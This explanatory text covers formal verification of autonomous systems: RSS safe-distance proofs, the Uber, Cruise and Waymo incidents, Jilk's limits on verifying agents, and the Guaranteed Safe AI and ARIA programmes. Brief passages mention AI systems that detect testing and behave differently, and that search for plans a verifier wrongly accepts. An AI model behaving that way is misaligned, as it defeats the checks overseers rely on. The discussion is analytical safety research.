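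A contract is easiest to enforce on a network that chooses commands. The robot can check each command against a verified model before sending it to the brakes, as Mitsch and Platzer do, and use the fallback if the command fails. The network itself then needs no proof. For a perception network, the robot can monitor the contract's assumptions, for instance by measuring the light. It cannot monitor the guarantee with the same camera and network, because the network reports "clear" both when the aisle is empty and when it has missed somebody. A second sensor can expose some of these failures. The laser scanner detects a person standing in the aisle whom the network has missed, but it does not detect the raised tines.

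## What has been proved about self-driving cars, and what did the proofs leave out?

Proofs about self-driving cars usually cover whether the car's decisions are safe, assuming that its sensors and networks report other road users correctly. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts with five rules that most drivers would recognise: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others haven't given you, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It then turns these rules into inequalities about distances, speeds and accelerations, which a computer can test while the car drives.

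### A safe following distance

Take two cars in a single lane. The driver in front may brake hard at any moment, and the self-driving car behind has to stop without hitting the car ahead. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the front car's. The rear car takes at most ρ seconds to respond. During that time it may still be accelerating at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. In the worst case:

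1. During the response time the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then needs a further (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
3. The front car stops after u²/(2B).

The gap at the start must therefore exceed

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²,

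d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

This is almost what a driver would leave by keeping two seconds behind the car ahead.

The formula only compares where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b is smaller than B, which means the front car brakes harder. The gap grows while the front car is faster. Once the speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

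### From one emergency to a whole journey

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is no longer safe by this formula. The rear car must then make the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is already standing still, it must not start moving while the situation is dangerous.

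A car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, and the proof goes through the journey one stretch at a time:

1. When the car first sets off, the gap is safe and it has not hit anyone.
2. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because two cars that touch have no gap.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, it was safe until that moment, so the car still has the distance d in which to respond. By the calculation above, it does not hit the car ahead before the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
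4. The next stretch then begins with a safe gap, and the argument repeats.

This proof uses induction, like the one for insertion sort, but over periods of time. It assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards.

A car in traffic has to respond to many vehicles at once, but RSS handles them one at a time. For each vehicle the car is following too closely, RSS limits the car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works only because the rule doesn't also require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. They extend the definitions to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and obstructed views, and use a similar induction for each.

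### What "safe" means when other drivers break the rules

For the full set of rules, they prove that no collisions occur if every road user complies. They call this "utopia". *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper on systems that assist human drivers, attaches the same condition to its guarantees.

The guarantee is weaker when a self-driving car shares the road with careless drivers. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to make the proper response, so a car that always makes it is never responsible, but it can still crash. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive.

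The definition of responsibility directly implies that a compliant car is never responsible. The value of this result depends on whether the definition agrees with what courts and the public regard as careful driving, which is a matter for validation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example where the result is awkward. A car follows another at a safe distance. The leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower runs into it. The follower complied and the leader did not, but the leader was not part of the collision, so it is unclear whether anyone is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring followers to allow for a hidden stationary car. At 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², this would require a gap of 45 m even without a response time, and they note that people on motorways often keep much less.

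RSS treats hidden pedestrians in a similar way. It lets a car assume that nobody will come out from behind a parked vehicle faster than a set speed. Without such an assumption, the car would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. This domain assumption covers children as well as adults. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gave a slightly different account. According to its findings, as summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction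 and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

A car at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) that responds within 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 7.4 m to stop. If a child appears closer than that, the car can avoid her only by steering or by having slowed down earlier, so a designer has to decide how much the car should slow down where children are likely to appear. The NTSB had not determined the cause of the collision when it published its preliminary findings.

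### Friction, slopes and brakes

The formula is easy to apply once someone has chosen b and B, but small changes to either value greatly change the result, as the table shows for the same two cars at 20 m/s.

| Weakest own braking (b) | Strongest braking ahead (B) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit (the car ahead stops dead) | 65.4 m |
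| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| 1 m/s², as on ice | 8 m/s² | 205.8 m |

If the self-driving car keeps a 40.4 m gap based on braking at 4 m/s², but brakes at only 3 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) explain in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* why nobody can simply look these numbers up. (Weast worked at Intel, which paid for the research.) The grip between tyres and road limits braking, and it changes with rain, ice, temperature and tread. If the grip allows braking at 4 m/s² on a level road, gravity reduces that to about 3 m/s² on a 10% downhill gradient. A bend with a radius of 150 m has the same effect at 20 m/s, because cornering uses 2.7 m/s² of grip and leaves only about 3 m/s² for braking. Brakes also fade when hot and weaken when wet. These conditions may affect the car ahead differently. On a snowy road, its tyres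 may run in a cleared track while those of the car behind are slightly to one side, on ice.

How hard the leader can brake is no easier to know. Most cars can't brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners can fit better tyres and brakes, so any fixed B will probably be wrong for some car on the road.

Koopman and colleagues show that a car would have to leave a very long gap if it tried to be safe in all conditions at once. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate a safe distance of 40.5 m if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g. The distance rises to 727 m if the rear car may be on ice, braking at as little as 0.05 g, and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake. Other drivers would hardly tolerate such a gap on a warm summer day. Even 727 m would not be enough in their example of an icy valley, where the car ahead slides down one side,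 part of the way up the other and then backwards into the car behind.

They also found a case in which the formula itself gives too small a distance. Suppose the self-driving car can brake at 8 m/s² and the old van ahead can brake at no more than 4 m/s². With the other figures unchanged, the formula gives a negative number, so any gap above zero counts as safe. But by the end of the response time, the car has gained 0.75 m on the van and is travelling at 21 m/s, while the van is travelling at 18 m/s. The car gains another 1.1 m before its stronger braking brings it down to the van's speed, at 15 m/s. With a gap of less than about 1.9 m, the car would hit the van while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the van's.

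This case does not contradict the 2017 proof, which assumes that b is smaller than B. The danger is that an engineer copies the formula without that assumption and then sensibly replaces B with an estimate for the particular vehicle ahead. Koopman and colleagues add a formula for this case and confirm the original for common situations.

The 2017 paper already partly answers the objections about grip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the figures can differ for wet, snowy or icy roads, and that regulators should set them because they express what one driver may reasonably expect of another. An agreed figure helps a court decide who was at fault, but it does not make a passenger any safer if the road is more slippery than the regulator assumed.

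Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain into many small regions, such as dry level roads or steep icy ones, each with its own limits on braking. Engineers can prove the distance rule for every region and test the worst case on a track. While driving, the car uses the weather, maps and its own measurements to judge which region it is in, and adjusts its following distance to match. They suggest treating children in the same way, with the car slowing down when it sees them nearby and slowing to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road. Dividing the domain makes the proofs more useful because each one rests on narrower assumptions. As they acknowledge, the uncertainty remains, but it is now about whether the car has picked the right region. Even if it has, conditions can change during an emergency stop, for example when the car reaches a patch of ice.

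### Has anyone checked the proofs, or the programs?

The proofs in the 2017 paper are ordinary mathematical prose. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, noted that correctness proofs for RSS rules were still written this way and that no proof assistant had checked them, which leaves room for human error in complicated traffic. He therefore restated RSS in a form closer to program verification. Each rule consists of a precondition that the car can test now and a response that keeps it safe from then on if the precondition is true. The response must avoid a collision, assuming others drive responsibly, and must itself count as responsible driving, so that others can make the same assumption about this car.

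Others have since put parts of RSS into formal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expressed some of it in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, because people could not derive the logical consequences of the rules as Mobileye had written them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes proofs in KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. The proofs show that the rules for movement along a lane are safe, for cars driving forwards and in reverse, and no stricter than necessary. They do not cover sideways movement. A car must stop before reversing, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the argument doesn't carry over directly.

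A proof about the rules does not show that a real car follows them, and Hasuo gives two reasons why this is hard to prove. The car's planning software combines numerical optimisation with machine learning, and compliance requires a rule for each of a great many kinds of traffic situation. He recommends avoiding the first problem with a simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control from the complex controller to a simple one when the RSS conditions are about to fail. The simple controller carries out only the proper responses. The complex controller needs no proof, as with Mitsch and Platzer's run-time tests, but it runs unsupervised in situations for which nobody has written a rule. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving such architectures safe, including ones with several levels of fallback,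 and applies it to a car that has to pull over.

Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye's test fleet of automated vehicles was using RSS. Programming a rule into a car does not prove that the program obeys it, and no company appears to have published such a proof for a driving program on public roads, whether for RSS or a comparable rule. The closest result is in *Slow Down, Move Over*, which uses refinement proofs and a correct translation to turn the verified rules into Python programs that drive simulated cars.

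### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's 2019 accident report, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was roughly 110 m away. A car at that speed can stop in well under 110 m on a dry road. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept failing to predict that she was about to cross in front of the car.

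The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, because Uber's engineers had built in a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. The car travelled about 19 m in that second and hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software's failure to work out what the pedestrian was and where she was going was a perception error that stemmed from a missing requirement. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the software could not classify her as a pedestrian there. The delay was also part of the design, and the program carried it out as intended. It relied on the domain assumption that the operator in the driving seat would be watching the road and would brake, but the operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate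 safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It did not attribute the crash to a coding fault, so a check of the implementation against Uber's design might well have succeeded.

The RSS rules would have required the car to brake, since a car must let even a pedestrian without right of way cross if she steps out at a safe distance. But a monitor can apply that rule only to the positions and movements it receives. For much of the 5.6 seconds, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object outside the car's path.

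### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise's recall report to NHTSA attributes this to the collision-detection software, which wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the data for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software had not kept track of them.

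The record clearly points to a perception error, and it also points to a gap in the requirements. Clearing the road after a minor bump is reasonable if nobody is under the car, but the designers had not required the car to establish that before moving. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind, which a car can do even when it doesn't know where the pedestrian is. It is impossible to tell from the public documents whether there was also a coding fault, because Cruise has not published the specification for its collision software.

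RSS does not cover the dragging. Hasuo's version of the safety theorem applies only until the car stops or collides, so a requirement about what to do after a crash has to come from somewhere else. Under the RSS rules, Cruise's car may not even have been responsible for the first impact, depending on whether it could have braked or swerved in time.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of such a bus. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to children getting off on one side and then passed the stop arm on the other. The agency opened an investigation in October and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

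At the time, Waymo described a perception problem, saying that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Its later recall documents describe a conflict between two requirements, stopping for school buses and keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to the passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it might be obstructing the bus, and then drive on "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle".

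Each requirement is sensible on its own, and somebody had to decide which takes precedence. The tools that Rozier describes could have exposed the conflict if engineers had written both requirements down formally and asked for a situation in which the bus has its lights on and the waiting car seems to be in its way. The published passage gives no sign that the program departed from its design. Both explanations may be correct, for different incidents.

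None of this would violate the RSS rules, which are about collisions. Waymo said it knew of no collisions and that the sensors and software that detect people had kept working while the cars drove past. The law is stricter because children may run across the road from behind the bus.

Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and, in December, reported a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the problem.

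An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent one of Waymo's remote assistants in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

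If the car was designed to rely on the remote assistant's answer, then the requirement was in place, but the domain assumption that remote assistants judge such scenes correctly was false. It is less clear why the car needed that answer. Its software may have been unable to tell whether the lights were flashing, or Waymo may have chosen to have a person confirm every such case. The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published this account in March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that they are also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March.

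Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's had recorded six. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

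NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the incidents after the update, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes finding the cause as one of the inquiry's aims. The new rule may have left out some situations, the cars may have failed to detect the lights, or the code may not do what Waymo's engineers intended. Wrong answers from remote assistants may also explain incidents besides the one on 12 January. Each cause would need a different fix. Another software update would address remote assistants' mistakes only if it changed when the car asks for help or how much it relies on the answer.

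## Can the behaviour of an AI agent be proved safe?

Mobileye's rules lend themselves to proof because a few speeds and distances determine whether two cars in a lane will collide. An AI agent, in the broadest sense, is any program that repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. It may drive a car, but it may also run a data centre or give medical advice, and for those tasks nobody has a short list of quantities that determine whether it does harm. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) tried to state in the most general terms what it would mean to verify such an agent. He concluded that researchers should stop using the language of certainty about general artificial intelligence.

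### No general test for good agents

In each cycle, Jilk's agent performs an action y and then receives a perception x. Its history is the record so far, y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₙxₙ, and its policy is a program that turns any history into the next action. The rules of conduct are a set G of all the histories that count as good. For the warehouse robot, G could contain every history in which a stop command follows each reading of 1,700 or less. An agent passes if, after any history in G, its next action keeps the history in G whatever it perceives next.

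Jilk proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it passes. He assumes that G excludes some histories and that an agent can always stay within G. The result then follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, provided that the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and that some programs have it and others don't.

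For any program Q, we can build a robot controller that runs one more step of Q after each scanner reading. The controller obeys the stop rule while Q is running, but ignores all later readings if Q finishes. It therefore passes if and only if Q never finishes. A general test for good agents would thus also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

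Jilk states the theorem with too weak a condition. He requires that, for each possible next perception, some action keeps the history in G, but his agent has to act before the perception arrives. Suppose G requires the agent to name the result of a coin toss in advance. Each result has a right answer, so G meets his condition, but no agent can be sure of staying in G. Testing agents against this G is therefore easy, because every agent fails. The theorem needs the stronger condition that some program can always find an action that is acceptable whatever happens next. This condition is close to the realizability that Rozier recommends checking, and the stop rule satisfies it.

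The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A controller with fixed memory has finitely many states, so a model checker could in principle search them all. But one kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the possibility of an exhaustive search is little help in practice.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Engineers need an answer only about the agent they are building, not a test that works for every agent, and they can design their agent so that a proof is feasible, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. Jilk accepts this and gives the simple example of an agent that never does anything. He expects proofs about a general intelligence to take a great deal of work, because each change to the code requires a new proof, and a proof about an agent that learns has to cover everything it might learn from. He says chip designers can manage the work of verification because the specification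 of a microprocessor is usually stable before they begin the logic design.

His other suggestion is a filter between the agent and its motors, which he calls a "deontological governor". (Deontological ethics judges actions by rules instead of consequences.) The filter reads the history and the agent's proposed action. If the action would keep the history in G, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action that would, trying every possible action if necessary. Developers can then retrain or replace the agent without a new proof, as long as they don't change the sensors or motors. Mitsch and Platzer's run-time test of a controller's decisions also has one component choose actions and another check them.

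The filter has to be able to compute whether an action is allowed, and Jilk points out a case where it can't. Suppose the agent wants to write a successor, and the rules allow only successors that always act well. To apply this rule exactly, the filter would have to perform the test that the theorem rules out. Jilk considers requiring every successor to run behind the same filter, although this restricts successors to the same inputs and outputs. As in proof-carrying code, the filter could instead refuse any successor that comes without a proof it can check. It would then reject some harmless successors, but it would never have to decide whether an arbitrary successor always acts well.

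The larger difficulty is choosing G, because the rules concern commands, while people care about what happens after the command. Somebody has to work backwards from acceptable outcomes to acceptable commands, which requires a model of the surroundings, including the people in them. Jilk thinks absolute guarantees of good outcomes are impossible for this reason, a view close to Smith's.

### Verifying decisions instead of outcomes

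Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster had proposed a way around this in 2013, and Jilk discusses their work at length. They start from systems in which one program makes the important decisions and other programs handle the fine control. On a satellite, for example, the decision-making program chooses a path and a conventional controller steers along it. The decision-making program keeps explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry that the program adds or removes as information arrives, so engineers can write formulas about beliefs and check them.

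The model checker runs the decision-making program itself, so nobody has to build a separate model of it. Wherever information might arrive from a sensor, the checker explores both the run in which it arrives and the run in which it doesn't. The result holds for every combination of the perceptions the engineers listed, whether or not those perceptions are true.

One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. The robot can satisfy this property and still leave someone under the rubble. If engineers assume that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, they can derive the stronger result that the robot will find the person or the area really is empty. Those assumptions belong in W, and model checking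 provides no evidence for them.

In another example, fuel venting from a broken line can knock a satellite off its path. Fisher and his colleagues tried to prove that the satellite would eventually return to the path, and failed. The failure exposed several bugs. In one, a command to go somewhere else could arrive during the recovery, and the satellite would then try to move to two places at once.

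Jilk objects that the 2013 work verifies an agent's intentions rather than its actions or their outcomes. He imagines a component that can output "act well" or "act badly" and always outputs the first. It would be easy to prove that its intentions are good, but the rest of the machine determines what happens. He concedes that the 2013 work is less trivial than this example, but objects that it makes verification manageable by leaving out how the agent interprets what it senses and how it carries out what it decides. Even a rule such as "never kill a human" needs a description of what counts as killing, and a list of methods will always be incomplete.

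Fisher and his colleagues had already said that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its overall effects, and they treated the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate question. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the proofs establish but disagree about how much that is worth.

The driverless-car accidents suggest that the narrower guarantee, that an agent's decisions are right given its beliefs, is worth having where the danger lies in how rules and goals interact. Waymo's cars had conflicting requirements to wait for school buses and to keep out of their way. If the planning software had kept explicit beliefs and goals, a check of its decisions could have found the conflict without any model of cameras or children. But a proof that a car always brakes when it believes somebody is about to cross its path would have done little to protect Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's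 software formed that belief too late for the car to stop. The guarantee also helps after an accident, since investigators who know that the decisions were right given the beliefs can concentrate on the sensors.

Large neural networks contain no list of beliefs that a model checker could read. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They note that verifying this would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models.

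### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for guarantees about outcomes because testing can miss serious failures, especially if someone is trying to cause them or if an AI system can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The paper proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a single output such as a plan, satisfies the specification in the world model.

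Two of their examples show how these components fit the reference model, and how much harder some tasks are than others.

| Component | In the reference model | Translating a program from C to Rust | Screening orders for DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | W | which inputs the program may receive, and what an attacker can do | how the structure of molecules relates to disease |
| Safety specification | R | the new program is equivalent to the old one and lacks certain security flaws | reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |
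| Verifier | the requirements check | a proof that the translation meets the specification | a proof that the risk from a given sequence is below a cautious limit |

What they call a safety specification is mostly a requirement in Jackson's sense, since it concerns effects in the world. If A is the AI system or its output, the verifier has to show that

W, A ⊨ R

or, more often, that R fails with at most some stated probability. Nobody has to understand A or trust whatever produced it, for the same reason that nobody has to trust an AI prover whose proofs a small kernel checks. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the public and regulators to debate W and R, which is easier when somebody has written them down.

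"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models run from level 0, where there is none, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully audited, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and the paper considers only the top three levels strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

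### Is an adequate world model possible?

The best-known critics are Andrew Dickson, who published his objections in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Like Smith, Dickson objects that a proof covers only a model. He also expects the models to be rough and the proofs to cover only short periods. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked its landing computer for design errors but had no proof that the landing would succeed.

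His strongest point concerns threats that involve living things. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its unusual simplicity, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need initial measurements. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

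Nora Ammann, one of the 17, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the temperature or measures everything that affects it. She wants models that allow everything the real system might do, even if they also allow things it never will. Whatever engineers prove about all the behaviours in such a model is also true of the real system.

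The warehouse robot shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. It needs a threshold of 1.7 m for stationary objects, and it takes up to 1.35 s to stop, counting the interval between readings. Suppose the only assumption in W about people is that they walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, in any direction. A person could come 2.0 m closer while the robot stops, so a threshold of 3.7 m is enough to ensure that the robot has stopped before they meet. The engineers don't need a theory of where people want to go. If W must also allow for people running at 6 m/s, the threshold rises to 9.8 m, and the robot may stand still for much of the day.

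The less the engineers know, the more possibilities their model has to allow, and the less the robot can do. One commenter on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both true and informative enough to be useful. Another asks how anyone could build one of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and verifying the system against all of them. That works for people in an aisle, whose movements are physically limited, but seems much less promising for a chatbot. If the model allows readers to react to a message in any way, it will include some reader who does harm after almost any message, so the chatbot can pass only by sending nothing. To narrow the set, somebody has to know which reactions are impossible.

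DNA screening raises the same problem. A machine that refused every sequence it could not prove harmless would be safe, but it might refuse nearly all new sequences, and the specification also requires it to accept useful ones.

### Bounds, short horizons and narrower tasks

Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. This is fairer to some earlier writing than to the 2024 paper. Martinez Suñe, in a comment on Dickson's essay, points out that in that paper the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to include doubts about the world model. Suppose a plan has n steps, and at each step the chance that the model goes wrong, if it has been right so far, is at most ε. A plan that is safe in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

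(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. (The true probability may be higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm.)

This is one reason Ammann recommends verifying an agent for a short period and letting it continue only if it passes again. She also describes a simplex architecture in which the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still recover after the agent's next steps, much like the "safeable" condition for ACAS X. Cutting a job into short pieces does not improve the odds by itself, because a hundred pieces at 99% each also give 37% overall. Shorter pieces help if the machine takes new measurements between them and corrects its model, or detects that the model has failed and switches to the backup in time.

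Engineers have to estimate the formula's ε from experience with the model, because no proof supplies it. That experience may mislead them if a powerful AI system searches for plans that the verifier will accept, because the search may favour plans for which the model is wrong. An AI prover that looks for faults in a proof checker creates the same problem.

A guaranteed system still needs monitoring, because the guarantee depends on W and the monitor checks for signs that W is false. The commenter who objects to Ammann's models is therefore mistaken in adding that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

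Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the critics. An AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so they think it reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the system's weights, where nobody can audit it. An attacker also needs less knowledge than a verifier, because one working plan is enough to do harm, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier accepts.

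Their case is stronger for narrower tasks. The first projects they suggest include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the synthesiser's safeguard is to compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, engineers can prove that the comparison is correct without modelling any cells. The proof would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list. Dickson, too, expects formal methods to keep removing bugs from critical software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but does not regard them as a substitute for work on AI safety.

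### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI may be the largest test of these ideas with a public plan. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds, and it runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. David Dalrymple led it first, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped such a demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified filter like Jilk's but with a world model.

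The plan has changed a great deal. In an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, the programme's leader explained why it had dropped a phase of machine-learning research. He had come to expect many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway, and thought ARIA would probably have selected none of the teams that applied. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million earmarked for that work went to mathematical theory and software tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

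The thesis describes aims and open questions, and reports no finished application from the programme itself. Its main evidence that verified components can withstand attack comes from HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. In HACMS, seL4 and other verified components held up against sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This result supports the implementation check for software, but it is not evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model for a general AI agent.

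Ammann accepts some of the critics' points. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding ways for people to examine these. She also says that a problem Dickson raised is unsolved: someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it is about the system in front of them and not another.

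According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects cover targets from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. For most such projects, W is comparatively small because it describes processors, inputs and attackers rather than human bodies or societies.

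If engineers prove that a program inside a sandbox can reach the outside only through one channel, the result holds for any agent they put there, however it works, just as the theorem about seL4 covers malicious programs. But a useful agent has to send output through the channel, such as a program repair or a molecule design, and the proof does not establish whether that output is safe to use.

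## What evidence do assessors require besides proof?

A proof about a car's decisions doesn't show how well its brakes work. Assessors, the people who judge whether a system may go into service, therefore need observations as well as deductions. Under the guidance on robots and autonomous systems in the University of York's *System-level verification*, developers should show that the whole system is safe mainly by testing it, in the real world or in simulation, with formal verification as an alternative. But tests alone are a poor substitute for proof, because the worst failures are so rare that tests can miss them.

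### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car causes a death r times per mile on average and drives n miles. The chance that it causes none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

n ≈ 3/r

When statisticians say that n miles without a death demonstrate a death rate below r with 95% confidence, they mean that a car with a rate of r or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. They do not mean that the car has a 95% chance of having a rate below r.

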